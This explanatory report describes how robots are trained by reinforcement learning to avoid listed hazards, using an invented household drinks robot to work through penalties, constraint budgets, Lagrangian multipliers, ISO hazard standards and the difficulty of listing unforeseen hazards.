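# Training robots to avoid hazards by reward, and why unforeseen mistakes recur

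## How a robot learns from rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical score for the outcome of each action. Roboticists use it to teach machines to walk, fly, grasp objects and move through buildings. They can also use it to teach safety. The designers list the dangers they expect, attach a penalty or a limit to each, and let the program search for behaviour that scores well. This report examines the claim that a robot trained only this way keeps repeating the mistakes that nobody foresaw. Whether that is true depends on how the training works and on which of three meanings "repeating" has.

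### Observation, action, reward

An imaginary household robot carries hot drinks from the kitchen to whoever asked for one. The numbers given for it below are also invented. Many times a second, the robot repeats the same cycle. Its cameras, its joint sensors and a tilt sensor in the gripper provide an observation. The control program turns that observation into an action, perhaps a small change in wheel speed or wrist angle. The robot rolls forward, the tea sways, and code written by the designers computes the reward for that step, which is always a single number. Then the next observation comes in.

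*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, formalizes the cycle. At time step t the agent, the part that learns and selects actions, receives a state Sₜ and selects an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. Whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including the robot's own motors and sensors and the code that computes the reward. A robot can learn a great deal about which actions bring reward, but in this framework it cannot alter the reward formula, because the formula defines its task.

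The framework also assumes that the state contains all the information about the past that is relevant to the future. Real sensors don't capture all of this information. A mug looks the same on camera whether the tea in it is lukewarm or close to boiling. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain.

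The rewards can be simple. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office gets zero most of the time and +1 for each can. The designers might add negative rewards for when it bumps into things or somebody yells at it. In a fuller version, it loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. For the drinks robot, the designers might give a positive reward when the mug arrives, subtract a little for every second the delivery lasts, and subtract much more when tea spills or the robot touches a person. The last two are penalties, which are negative rewards that the code gives when a hazard on the designers' list occurs.

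### Adding up a run

Training maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. Counting from the present step, the textbook's formula is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards weigh nearly as much as close ones.

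Suppose the drinks robot takes ten steps a second and its designers set the discount rate, γ, to 0.99. A penalty that arrives ten seconds after an action then enters the return at about 37% of its size, and one that arrives a minute after at about 0.25%. With γ at 0.999, the one-minute figure rises to about 55%. The discount rate therefore largely determines how far in the future a danger can be and still affect what the robot does. The return also excludes anything that happens after a run ends, so if the designers end each run when the mug is on the table, nothing that happens to the mug afterwards counts.

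Rewards often come well after the actions that caused them, so many learning programs also estimate a value for each state, which is the expected return from that state onwards. If tea tends to spill a second after the robot takes the kitchen corner at speed, the estimated value of approaching the corner at speed falls, and the program shifts towards slower approaches. A penalty can therefore discourage earlier behaviour that did no immediate damage.

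### The policy, and why it is a neural network

The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. It is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. If there are only a few states, a table can hold the whole policy. The can-collecting robot has two states, battery high and battery low, so its table needs two rows.

A robot with a camera cannot use the table, because there are more possible images than atoms in the universe and it will almost never receive exactly the same one twice. Engineers therefore use a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, which takes in the images and sensor readings and outputs an action. Training starts from a policy whose actions are close to random. The program runs the policy, compares the returns, and slightly adjusts the weights so that actions which led to better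 returns become more probable. Adjusting the weights for one doorway also changes the robot's behaviour at every doorway that resembles it.

That spreading lets a robot cope with a hallway it has never been in. It also means that the network always outputs some action, however strange the scene, and whether that action is sensible depends on how far the training carries over. A penalty for touching people may or may not teach the drinks robot to slow down near anything that moves, which would also protect a dog that nobody thought of. The reward formula alone does not determine whether the robot learns this.

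### Exploration, and why most of it happens in simulation

A learning program cannot find out that an action brings a reward unless the robot takes it. It has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and balance this against repeating what already works. Common methods explore by adding random variation to the robot's actions. Random exploration may break safety limits, and on a real robot that often ends in a major system failure, according to Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), a post by Puze Liu and three fellow researchers.

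Most of the attempts take place in a simulator, a program that computes how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a survey of what the method has achieved on physical robots, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) call trial and error on hardware often inefficient, unsafe or both. A simulator can also run thousands of virtual robots at once. Four-legged walking is among the most mature uses of the method. Researchers typically train the walking policy in simulation, then run it on the real robot with no further training. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, they vary the simulated physics from run to run or fit parts of the simulator to data from real motors. Robots can also learn directly on hardware, but this needs automatic rewards and some way to reset the scene after each attempt. Gao and colleagues cite a system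 that learned assembly and cable routing in 25 to 50 minutes on real robots.

Tang and colleagues note that an exact replica of the world is usually unachievable. A simulated kitchen contains only the objects and physics that its builders put into it. If they left out small children, the robot cannot have an accident with one in the simulation, however many deliveries it makes.

### Robots that take instructions

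Many recent robots instead learn through a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motion. According to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), engineers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, then train it further to output robot actions. Most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Told to "take the tea to the armchair", such a model would link the words to objects in view and compute the movements.

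Large networks of this kind run only a few times a second, but the motors need commands tens of times a second, so most models for handling objects output a chunk of future actions at once. While the robot executes a chunk, it relies on an increasingly outdated observation.

Robots are usually trained by imitation. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes training data made up of large sets of robot demonstrations, each pairing camera images and a sequence of actions with an instruction that states the goal. The program adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated actions more probable, without using a reward. Gao and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, which optimises outcomes rather than fitting actions. They note that demonstrations also carry knowledge that is hard to put into a formula, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Similarly, a person carrying tea keeps it away from the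 edge of the table even though no one has written a rule about edges.

Developers have started to use reward at a later stage of training. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called RECAP, which estimates how much better than expected each action turned out and trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions together. Such methods are still the exception, as only two of the 22 main models they compare have reinforcement learning as their distinctive choice for training after the initial stage. Another model passes its commands to a separate walking policy that learned by reward.

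### Hazard and harm, listed and unlisted

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, which is injury or damage to people, animals, property or the robot. A mug of near-boiling tea within a toddler's reach is a hazard because it could scald the child, even if it never does.

A listed hazard is one that the designers wrote into the reward or the limits before training, and any hazard that neither of these represents is unlisted. A hazard can be unlisted even if the designers thought of it. For example, they may have worried about toddlers but left them out because the robot had no reliable way of recognising one. Unforeseen hazards are the unlisted ones that nobody thought of.

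For each hazard listed in the reward, the code needs a detector, meaning a sensor or program that determines whether the hazard or the harm has occurred. Gao and colleagues discuss a walking robot whose reward combines terms for motion, effort, collisions and contact. They write that such terms take little computation in simulation, "but unmeasured conditions remain unprotected". A program can calculate the distance to a cup from positions it already has, but it needs other evidence to determine whether the cup is clean.

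Suppose the drinks robot is penalized for only two events, a spill while its gripper holds the mug and contact with a person. It sets the tea down on a low table with a cloth that hangs over the edge, and receives the full reward for a delivery. Two minutes later, a toddler pulls the cloth and the tea spills. The gripper was empty and the robot touched nobody, so neither detector fires and the robot receives no penalty.

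### Reward alone, and what working robots add to it

A robot "trained only by reward for avoiding hazards" learns to be careful only from a task reward combined with penalties or limits for the listed hazards. The limits are part of the training problem, which is formally called a constrained Markov decision process when it caps the expected amount of each hazard. Nobody demonstrates the task, no separate program checks the robot's actions before the motors carry them out, and no person stands by to take over.

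Few working robots fit that description. Vision-language-action models learn mainly by imitation. Tang and colleagues report that companies such as ANYbotics and Boston Dynamics have built reinforcement learning into the control systems of their walking robots. In some of the research designs they review, the learned policy runs on top of a controller that engineers derived from a model of the robot's mechanics, and that controller handles disturbances. Hand-written limits make sense where the physics is known, and Robohub notes that engineers can write collision avoidance and joint limits directly as formulas. Gao and colleagues hold that safe exploration on real robots still requires human oversight and physical safeguards.

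The claim therefore concerns robots trained by reward alone, which manufacturers have good reason to avoid building. But it also matters for robots that combine reward with demonstrations, hand-written limits and a human supervisor. If those other safeguards all miss a particular danger, the robot has only its reward training to help it avoid that danger, and is no safer against it than a robot trained by reward alone.

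### Three ways to repeat a mistake

People can agree with the claim, or reject it, while meaning different things by "keeps repeating".

They may mean that the robot never registers the event as a mistake. This kind of training changes the policy only through rewards, penalties and limits, and the scald affected none of them. The delivery earned the full reward, so further training would tend to make that placement on the cloth more likely. This follows from the definitions alone, provided the harm doesn't affect the reward. Sometimes it does by accident. The textbook's can-collecting robot may lose points when somebody yells at it, and a drinks robot with the same penalty might well lose some if the toddler's parent came in and yelled before the run ended.

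They may instead have in mind a fixed policy, copied to many robots. Gao and colleagues separate execution from training: while a robot works, new observations update its estimate of the scene and so change its next action, but they need not change the model's parameters. If the manufacturer freezes those parameters and ships ten thousand drinks robots, each robot will choose among its actions with the same probabilities when given the same observations. The same accident can therefore happen in any home with a low table and a hanging cloth. A scald in one home does not change the robots in the others, even if everyone, including the manufacturer, recognises it as a mistake. However, a robot with frozen parameters may act differently the second time if it can store records of past events and use them later.

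"Recur" may also mean that a mistake comes back after someone has corrected it. Suppose designers learn that someone was scalded after a robot put a mug on a hanging tablecloth. They add a penalty for putting mugs on hanging cloths, retrain the robot and confirm that the behaviour has gone. Half a year later they train it to unload the dishwasher, and it starts putting mugs on tablecloths again. The usually suspected cause is forgetting, the loss of learned behaviour in a neural network when later training data no longer contain the situations that taught it. The penalty may still be in the code, but it never applied during the dishwasher training if none of those runs included a tablecloth. How often forgetting happens can't be worked out from the definition of the return, only from experiments.

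## Listing the hazards before training

The drinks robot received no penalty for the tablecloth accident because nobody had put it on the list of hazards. Someone has to write that list before training starts. Machinery builders were listing hazards long before robots learned from rewards, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes procedures for doing so.

### What the standards require

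ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), which engineers cite as ISO 12100, sets out the general method. A team first defines the limits of the machine, such as who will use it, where and for how long. It then identifies the hazards and estimates the risk of each, which ISO defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a risk is too high, the team tries to design the hazard out. A sealed lid on the mug, for example, would remove much of the risk of spilling without any learning. If redesign fails, the team adds safeguards, and it warns users about any risk that remains.

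ISO bases these principles on knowledge and experience of how people have designed and used machines, and of past accidents. The team must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the designer did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. The 2010 edition does not cover damage to pets or property.

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), or ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, and the drinks robot would count as a "mobile servant robot". The standard includes pets and property where appropriate, and covers both intended use and use under conditions "which can reasonably be foreseen". It has separate headings for hazards such as battery charging, the robot's shape, its motion, people who don't notice it, navigation errors and incorrect autonomous decisions. An annex lists typical hazards, but ISO warns engineers not to treat the list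 as complete. They must look for hazards again in each new design, with particular attention to matters such as wrong decisions by the robot, animals that jump in front of it and uncertainty about the objects it handles.

A hazard can be foreseeable even if the team didn't foresee it. Most parents could have predicted that a toddler would pull a hanging cloth, so the scald was arguably foreseeable. A more careful team would have caught some of the hazards missing from the list.

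A machine can also do harm while every part works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with this problem in cars, where a camera may misread a scene or the specification may leave a situation out. It applies only to road vehicles, but its way of sorting scenarios is useful for robots too. Engineers ask whether a scenario is hazardous and whether they know about it. With invented examples for the drinks robot, that gives four areas:

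| | Known to the team | Unknown to the team |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: carrying tea down an empty hall | Area 4: a balloon drifts past and the robot waits |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: taking the kitchen corner too fast | Area 3: tea on a hanging cloth, with a toddler in the room |

Once someone reports the scald, the tablecloth scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, but it stays unlisted until the designers act on the report.

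According to the summary of ISO 21448 in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), engineers cannot count the scenarios in area 3 but must show that the remaining risk from them meets a stated criterion. They must also monitor the vehicles in use. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), gives an example criterion of one accident per a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A maker of drinks robots would need an equivalent figure for homes.

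ISO is revising all three standards. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still current. According to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a regularly updated page by IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, two drafts were voted down and a third came out for comment in August 2026. The third draft adds the effects of machine learning, including "unintended self-developing behaviour", and a note that teams can use the same process for damage to pets and property. Its annex of example hazards has hardly changed. ISO confirmed the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 in 2020. The replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, had reached the final draft by June 2026 and extends the scope to service robots in commercial use. ISO 21448 is in its first edition, from June 2022, and the second, ISO's *Road vehicles*, was a working draft in July 2026.

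### What usually gets onto the list

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that robot safety has traditionally meant physical safety. Cars should not collide, arms should not drop things, humanoids should not fall over, and robots that work beside people should not press on them too hard. Formally, the robot and its surroundings must stay out of an unsafe subset of physical states. Engineers can write this subset as a formula over positions, speeds, forces and joint angles. Robots already measure many of these quantities, so detecting an unsafe state takes little extra work.

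Research has a similar emphasis. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with recent work on avoiding collisions, mechanisms that yield on contact, and handling falls. His other categories were cybersecurity, standards and ethics, so the count can't show how many of the studies considered what the objects around the robot were.

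Sinha and colleagues propose a wider taxonomy for "generalist" robots, which take instructions for many different tasks. It has three branches:

- **Contextual hazards** depend on the situation around the robot as it unfolds. They include the physical hazards above and also violations of semantic safety, the common-sense constraints that follow from what things are and how they relate to each other.
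- **Misalignment** means that the robot acts against people's values although the user meant no harm. A robot might pick up a bag of chips as planned and crush the chips. The branch also takes in rude gestures, deception and robots that merely feel unsafe to the people around them.
- **Adversarial actors** misuse the robot or attack it, for instance by editing warning signs out of its camera images.

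A hazard list for a household robot mostly concerns contextual hazards, and of those the semantic ones are much harder to write down.

Many hazards depend on what an object is. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. A collision check can't distinguish a peanut from a raisin. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds that contents and material matter too, since a full cup needs a different motion from an empty one near electronics, and metal poses a different risk from plastic near a microwave.

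Other hazards arise from a relation between objects that are harmless apart. The mug, the cloth and the toddler are one example. Tsai and colleagues describe another, in which a lamp's cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher.

Whether an action is safe can also depend on what happened earlier. If someone has loosened a container's lid, lifting it by the lid is now unsafe, though the container may look the same. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is still rinsing it when another task interrupts. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The robot can't tell whether any paint remains from looking at the folded cloth or from a task record that reads "cleaned".

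Penalties also work less well when harm is delayed. Sinha and colleagues place physical and semantic safety on a spectrum, with semantic safety depending more on context and involving a longer gap between the violation and the harm. A robot that leaves a blanket on a space heater breaks no limit on force or speed when it lets go. Even if the designers wrote a penalty for fire, discounting would shrink it by the time the blanket caught, and a fire after the end of the run would bring no penalty.

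The list also omits some well-known hazards because the robot lacks the sensors to perceive them. Sinha and colleagues mention spoiled milk, which a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect before serving it.

### Can anyone finish the list?

Sinha and colleagues argue that "enumerating the long tail of semantic constraints is infeasible", where the long tail is the very large number of situations that are each rare. In their account, physical safety can be formalized generally and concisely because geometry describes the states well enough. Semantic safety would need a description that also captured what everything in the scene is, how the things relate and how all of this changes over time, which they consider extremely hard to define. Without that description, engineers can't mark off a region of unsafe states and have to write down cases one by one.

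Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, make the slightly weaker claim that such constraints are "hard to exhaustively enumerate". *Social Impact*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, and concludes that there are too many ways of going wrong to specify for each task. All of these are expert judgements rather than proofs.

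Simple arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose a home contains 200 kinds of object, which is an invented but modest figure. The number of different pairs is

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

and the number of different triples is

200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400.

An engineer who spent one minute on each pair of objects would need about eight working weeks. Triples, like the one in the tablecloth accident, would take about ten and a half working years at the same speed. If every object can be in either of two conditions, such as hot or cold, each triple splits into eight cases and the total passes ten million. That total still leaves out the order of events and who is in the room.

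The count overstates the work in one respect, because the great majority of combinations are harmless and a general rule can cover many of the rest. For example, "Put nothing flammable on a heater" covers blankets, newspapers and soft toys. If a few hundred such rules cover nearly all the dangerous triples, nobody needs to examine all 1,313,400.

But a general rule only works if the program applying it can recognise that a thing is flammable and that the white box under the window is a heater. Rules also need exceptions. For example, a rule against putting objects on a hot stove has to allow kettles. There are too many combinations of objects to list them all, but a short list of general rules could still work if a machine can apply them reliably, which experiments would have to test.

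An incomplete list of hazards may also be good enough. ISO 21448 requires engineers to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low, not that no such scenarios exist. A list that omits only rare, minor hazards might meet that requirement, but some rare hazards in a home can kill people.

### Listing causes or listing outcomes

Designers have another way to shorten the list. They can write down causes, such as "cord under wheel", or outcomes, such as "something broke".

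A penalty for an outcome also covers causes that nobody thought of. If the drinks robot loses 50 points whenever a mug breaks, the penalty applies whether it dropped the mug, knocked it with an elbow or put it on a sloping shelf. Penalties for a few outcomes, such as burns, falls, breakages and fires, can cover an enormous number of causes.

The robot's program has to detect that the outcome occurred, which is difficult. The robot may have left the room by then, or spilled tea may seep into a laptop that fails the next day. A breakage detector will also go off when a child throws a cup, and the robot then loses points for something it didn't do. Such errors would largely average out over many thousands of runs, but serious accidents are too rare to rely on that.

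A reward based on outcomes also registers harm only after it happens. Nobody is hurt in a simulator, but the robot can learn about a toddler pulling a cloth only if the builders included the toddler, the cloth and the physics of pulling it. When training uses real robots, a person has to be burned before the policy can learn from the burn.

Penalising causes has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A cord detector can trigger a penalty before the wheel reaches a cord, soon after the action that led to it, which makes learning easier. But it protects only against cords, though the robot may also learn to avoid things that look like them. It also penalises the robot for rolling over a cord that would have done no damage.

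The definitions in ISO 12100 suggest a compromise. They distinguish a hazard, a hazardous situation in which a person is exposed to it, a hazardous event that can cause harm, and the harm itself. In the tablecloth case these are the hot tea, the toddler within reach of it, the sliding cloth and the scald. Designers can attach a penalty at any of these points. A penalty for "hot drink within reach of a small child" covers the cloth, a low shelf and the arm of a sofa, and it applies before anyone gets hurt. But the robot must be able to recognise small children and tell hot tea from cold, and someone still has to think of hot drinks and children together.

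Basing the reward on the outcome alone is a poor choice for severe harm, because the robot gets no useful signal until an injury occurs. The outcome works better as a backstop to a list of known situations, where it can at least reveal that the list was incomplete.

Automated searches for unknown scenarios depend on the same choice. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a program writes descriptions of scenes with features such as clutter or narrow passages, then runs them in a simulator with an autonomous navigation system. If the system breaks a safety limit at any moment, the program labels the scene area 3, unknown and unsafe. It labels every other scene area 1, known and safe. The search can therefore discover new causes of violations that engineers have already defined, but if a scene led to harm that no limit covered, the program would label it safe.

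### Longer lists from injury records and language models

Hospitals have recorded household accidents for decades, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about what is dangerous. Researchers at Google DeepMind have combined hospital records with language models to produce long lists of hazards and safety rules.

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some questions started from hospital injury reports. Others started from ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and people wearing head cameras. A model that handles both images and text proposed a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote instructions with good, neutral and bad consequences, along with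 rules to prevent the bad ones. The benchmark contains about 2.9 million instructions. Its 1,140 human labels are all in the test set.

The researchers assembled "constitutions" from the rules. These are plain-language lists of rules placed at the start of a model's instructions. They then measured how often the model's judgements agreed with people's. The best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement, higher than constitutions written by people or no constitution. Automatically amending the rules raised another generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6% and tended to make the rules more general.

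In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen while the stove is still on. The model classified this as a violation and cited a rule about addressing potential hazards, particularly those involving fire or electricity. The rule doesn't mention stoves, so the model had to infer that it applied. A short list of general rules depends on the model making such inferences reliably.

Even at 84.3% agreement, though, about one judgement in six differed from what people thought. The questions are also about written instructions, whereas the drinks robot's mistake was exactly where it put a mug. Injury reports describe accidents that people have with slicers, chairs and lawnmowers, so they may leave out mistakes that only a robot would make. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) reject waiting for reports of robot accidents instead,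 because these are still few and each one may mean that somebody got hurt.

The ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark draws on a US system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from roughly 100 hospitals. The researchers rebalanced the 2023 reports across diagnoses so that common injuries would not crowd out rare ones. The benchmark is much smaller than the first ASIMOV collection, but people checked it more thoroughly. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos of five to ten seconds in which a safe situation turns unsafe, and 164 images paired with a physical limit of the robot, such as the heaviest load it can lift. Five people rated each written scenario and video.

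GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on questions about actions, with a top score of 74% for judging how a proposed action would change the risk. On video, accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, by 40% for GPT-5, and by a smaller amount for Gemini. Gemini's estimate of the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.

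The models did worst on images. Jindal and colleagues told each model what the robot could not do, then asked it to point to objects or places that respected the limit. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers violated it. The hazard was listed in plain words, but the models often failed to apply it to the picture. Extra computing time for reasoning helped, as did further training on worked examples of such reasoning.

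These were the leading models of September 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The test's design matters more for anyone who wants a model to write a hazard list. The models chose the likely injury from four options, one of which was always correct, so a guess would have been right a quarter of the time. An engineer listing hazards has no options to choose from. The researchers also removed scenarios on which the raters disagreed, which makes the scores more reliable but leaves out the ambiguous situations that are common in homes.

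Both benchmarks test models that can read rules. The drinks robot learns only from reward, so even an excellent set of generated rules will not affect it until someone turns each rule into a number that a program can compute while the robot moves.

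## Turning each hazard into a penalty or a limit

Designers have two standard ways to turn a hazard into a number a robot can learn from. They can subtract a penalty from the reward each time a listed hazard occurs, or they can count the hazards separately and limit the average count.

### The two formulas

With penalties, the code computes this at every step:

reward = task reward − Σ wᵢ · (hazard i occurred)

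The bracket equals 1 if the detector for hazard i fires during the step and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the size of the penalty, and Σ adds the penalties for all listed hazards. The result is still a single number, so any ordinary reinforcement learning program can train on it.

With limits, the code leaves the task reward alone and keeps a separate tally for each hazard, called its cost. The designers give each cost a budget dᵢ. The program then has to

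maximise expected return, subject to expected cost i ≤ dᵢ for every listed hazard i,

where "expected" means averaged over many runs. This is the constrained Markov decision process. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a collection of simulated safety tasks, explain its attraction. Penalties leave the designer to balance performance against safety by choosing weights, whereas limits let the training program find the balance. Researchers have also tried capping the probability of a violation, or ruling out violations at every step, but a cap on the expected total is the most common choice.

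### What a penalty buys

Suppose the drinks robot can reach the armchair by two routes. All the numbers are invented. The robot earns 20 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for each second it takes. The short route takes 10 seconds and has a 2% chance of a collision, while the long one takes 14 seconds and has a 0.1% chance. The robot can also decline the job, which scores 0. To keep the sums simple, there is no discounting, and the robot completes the delivery even if it has a collision.

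If a collision costs w points, the average scores are:

short route: 20 − 10 − 0.02w = 10 − 0.02w

long route: 20 − 14 − 0.001w = 6 − 0.001w

The two are equal when 0.019w = 4, so w is about 210. The long route falls below zero when w exceeds 6,000.

| Penalty per collision | Short route scores | Long route scores | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | always short |
| 200 | 6 | 5.8 | always short |
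| 300 | 4 | 5.7 | always long |
| 5,000 | −90 | 1 | always long |
| 7,000 | −130 | −1 | decline every job |

A penalty therefore sets how much time the robot will give up to avoid a collision. Since each second loses the robot one point, a penalty of 200 makes a collision exactly as bad as 200 seconds of waiting. A robot trained with this penalty saves four seconds per delivery and runs into something once in every fifty deliveries, even though the training has worked perfectly. It scores higher this way because the penalty multiplied by the difference in risk is smaller than the four points it saves. The designers may have thought of 200 as a severe penalty because a delivery earns only 20.

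The table also shows that the robot's behaviour changes abruptly. Raising the penalty from 300 to 5,000 changes nothing, because the robot already takes the safest route it has. Above 6,000, it declines every delivery. A penalty that high treats a collision as worse than 100 minutes of waiting, and most people would set it far higher if the collision scalded a child. Declining would then be the right choice for a robot that collides once in a thousand deliveries, though it may look like a training failure. Cutting the penalty would get the robot moving again without making it any safer.

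### Spending a budget

Now the designers drop the penalty and set a budget of 0.005 collisions per delivery, or one in 200. The short route alone would exceed the budget fourfold, and the long route alone would use only a fifth of it. If the robot takes the short route on a share p of its deliveries, it uses up the budget exactly when

0.02p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.005,

which gives p ≈ 0.21. The best policy chooses at random and takes the short route about 21% of the time. It scores 6.84 on average, against 6 for always taking the long route. Those short-route deliveries cause about 84% of the collisions.

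*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) describes another case of such mixing, in which sensors had a limit on how often they could transmit. The limit fell between the transmission rates of two fixed policies, so the best policy that met the limit had to switch between them at random.

A robot that maximises return will use up its collision budget whenever doing so brings in more reward. If ten thousand drinks robots each made ten deliveries a day, they could have 500 collisions a day and stay within budget. Because the budget applies to the average, it also doesn't limit the collisions in any one home. If one home has an especially long detour, the robots gain most by taking the short route there, so that household would have more than its share of collisions.

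When costs build up over a run, a limit on the average cost can still allow a few very bad runs. A limit of 25, for example, allows nine runs with no cost and a tenth with a cost of 250. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that a cap on expected cost doesn't directly express whether each request stays within the limit. Designers who want every run to stay within the limit have to write a different constraint. If they required the collision risk of every delivery to be below 0.5%, the drinks robot would always take the long route, and the average score would drop from 6.84 to 6.

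### How the multiplier finds the price

Ordinary training programs maximise a single number and have no place for a separate limit. The usual solution is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty and lets the program adjust its size. The adjustable penalty is called a multiplier and written λ (lambda). With one hazard, training alternates between two steps. The program improves the policy on

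return − λ · (cost − budget),

and then it updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (average cost − budget)),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the robot exceeds its budget, falls while the robot is under it, and never goes below zero.

Suppose α = 1,000 for the drinks robot, λ starts at 0, and the robot finds the best policy for the current λ before each update. At first it always takes the short route and exceeds the budget by 0.015, so λ rises by 15 at each update and reaches 225 after fifteen updates. Because λ is now above 210, the robot switches to the long route. Its cost is then 0.004 below the budget, so λ falls by 4 at each update. After four updates λ is 209, and the robot switches back. From then on λ stays near 210, so over a long period the rises of 15 and the falls of 4 must cancel out. The robot therefore spends 4 updates in every 19 on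 the short route, or 21%, which is the same share as before.

However, the 21% is an average over training. If the designers stopped at an arbitrary update and shipped that policy, the robot would take the same route every time. A neural network usually changes more gradually than this, but the multiplier can still overshoot. One of the methods that Tomilin and colleagues compare is designed largely to reduce these swings.

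The multiplier settles near 210 because one route earns 4 more points than the other but has 0.019 more collisions, and 4 divided by 0.019 is about 210. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) gives the general rule for a program that decides which measurements are worth paying for. The best multiplier is the difference in value divided by the difference in cost between the two options on either side of the budget. According to the paper, this multiplier applies to the problem with an average budget, and a hard budget may allow only a lower value.

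With a budget above 0.02, the drinks robot can take the short route every time and λ stays at zero. With a budget below 0.001, even the long route is too risky to take every time, so the robot must decline some jobs and λ rises to 6,000. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that a suitable multiplier exists if the robot may randomise and at least one policy stays strictly within the budget. Its proof also gives a multiplier of zero whenever the best policy leaves part of the budget unused.

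Each further cut of the same size in the budget therefore lowers the reward by at least as much as the one before. Tomilin and colleagues saw something similar in simulation when they trained one method with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Cutting the budget from 25 to 15 lowered the scores by much more than increasing it from 25 to 35 raised them.

Both methods subtract a weighted cost, so the practical difference is whether the designer or the training algorithm sets the weight. *SafeDojo* (2026), which applies the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model, argues that a fixed weight makes the result sensitive to a hand-picked number, and that a high reward can still outweigh the penalty for breaking the limit. In the CRAX tasks, subtracting costs directly from the reward kept the robot within budget half the time, against 96% for a basic Lagrangian method, though the Lagrangian method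 often earned little reward. Designers who use a multiplier still have to choose the budget, and choosing 0.005 collisions per delivery is as much a judgement about acceptable harm as choosing a penalty of 210. The budget is easier to discuss, though, because it is stated in collisions.

### What real formulas contain

Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, trained a two-armed robot on wheels to wipe a whiteboard and sweep rubbish off a table. It first learned a repertoire of short movements in a rough simulation, where the reward included this safety term:

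−0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2 · (collision) − 0.05 · (excessive force)

Here a is the action, a list of 17 numbers that control the base, the camera and both hands. The previous action is a_prev. The squared double bars mean that the code squares each number and adds up the results. The four parts penalise large actions, abrupt changes, collisions and excessive force on the robot.

Hu and colleagues could use the same four terms with the same weights in all their environments because the terms describe only the robot's motion and its contacts. The penalty for a collision is 0.2 whether the robot touches a table leg or a child. The weights also determine how serious each hazard is relative to the others, which is easy to overlook. One step in collision carries the same penalty as a change of action whose squared size is 2, and a hard knock that triggers both of the last two terms carries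 a penalty of 0.25.

The CRAX tasks use limits. Their simulated robots include a sphere, a humanoid, a six-legged walker and a small arm. The tasks have five types of cost. The last column gives invented equivalents for the drinks robot.

| Type of cost | When the simulated robot incurs it | Possible use on the drinks robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | It hits an obstacle, or enters a marked zone, where the cost can grow with depth | The area around a play mat |
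| Velocity | It exceeds a speed limit | Carrying a full mug |
| Height | It rises above a ceiling, and the cost grows with the excess | Lifting hot tea above a seated person |
| Contact | A restricted limb touches the ground | The gripper touching the hob |
| Boundary | It leaves the permitted area | The top of the stairs |

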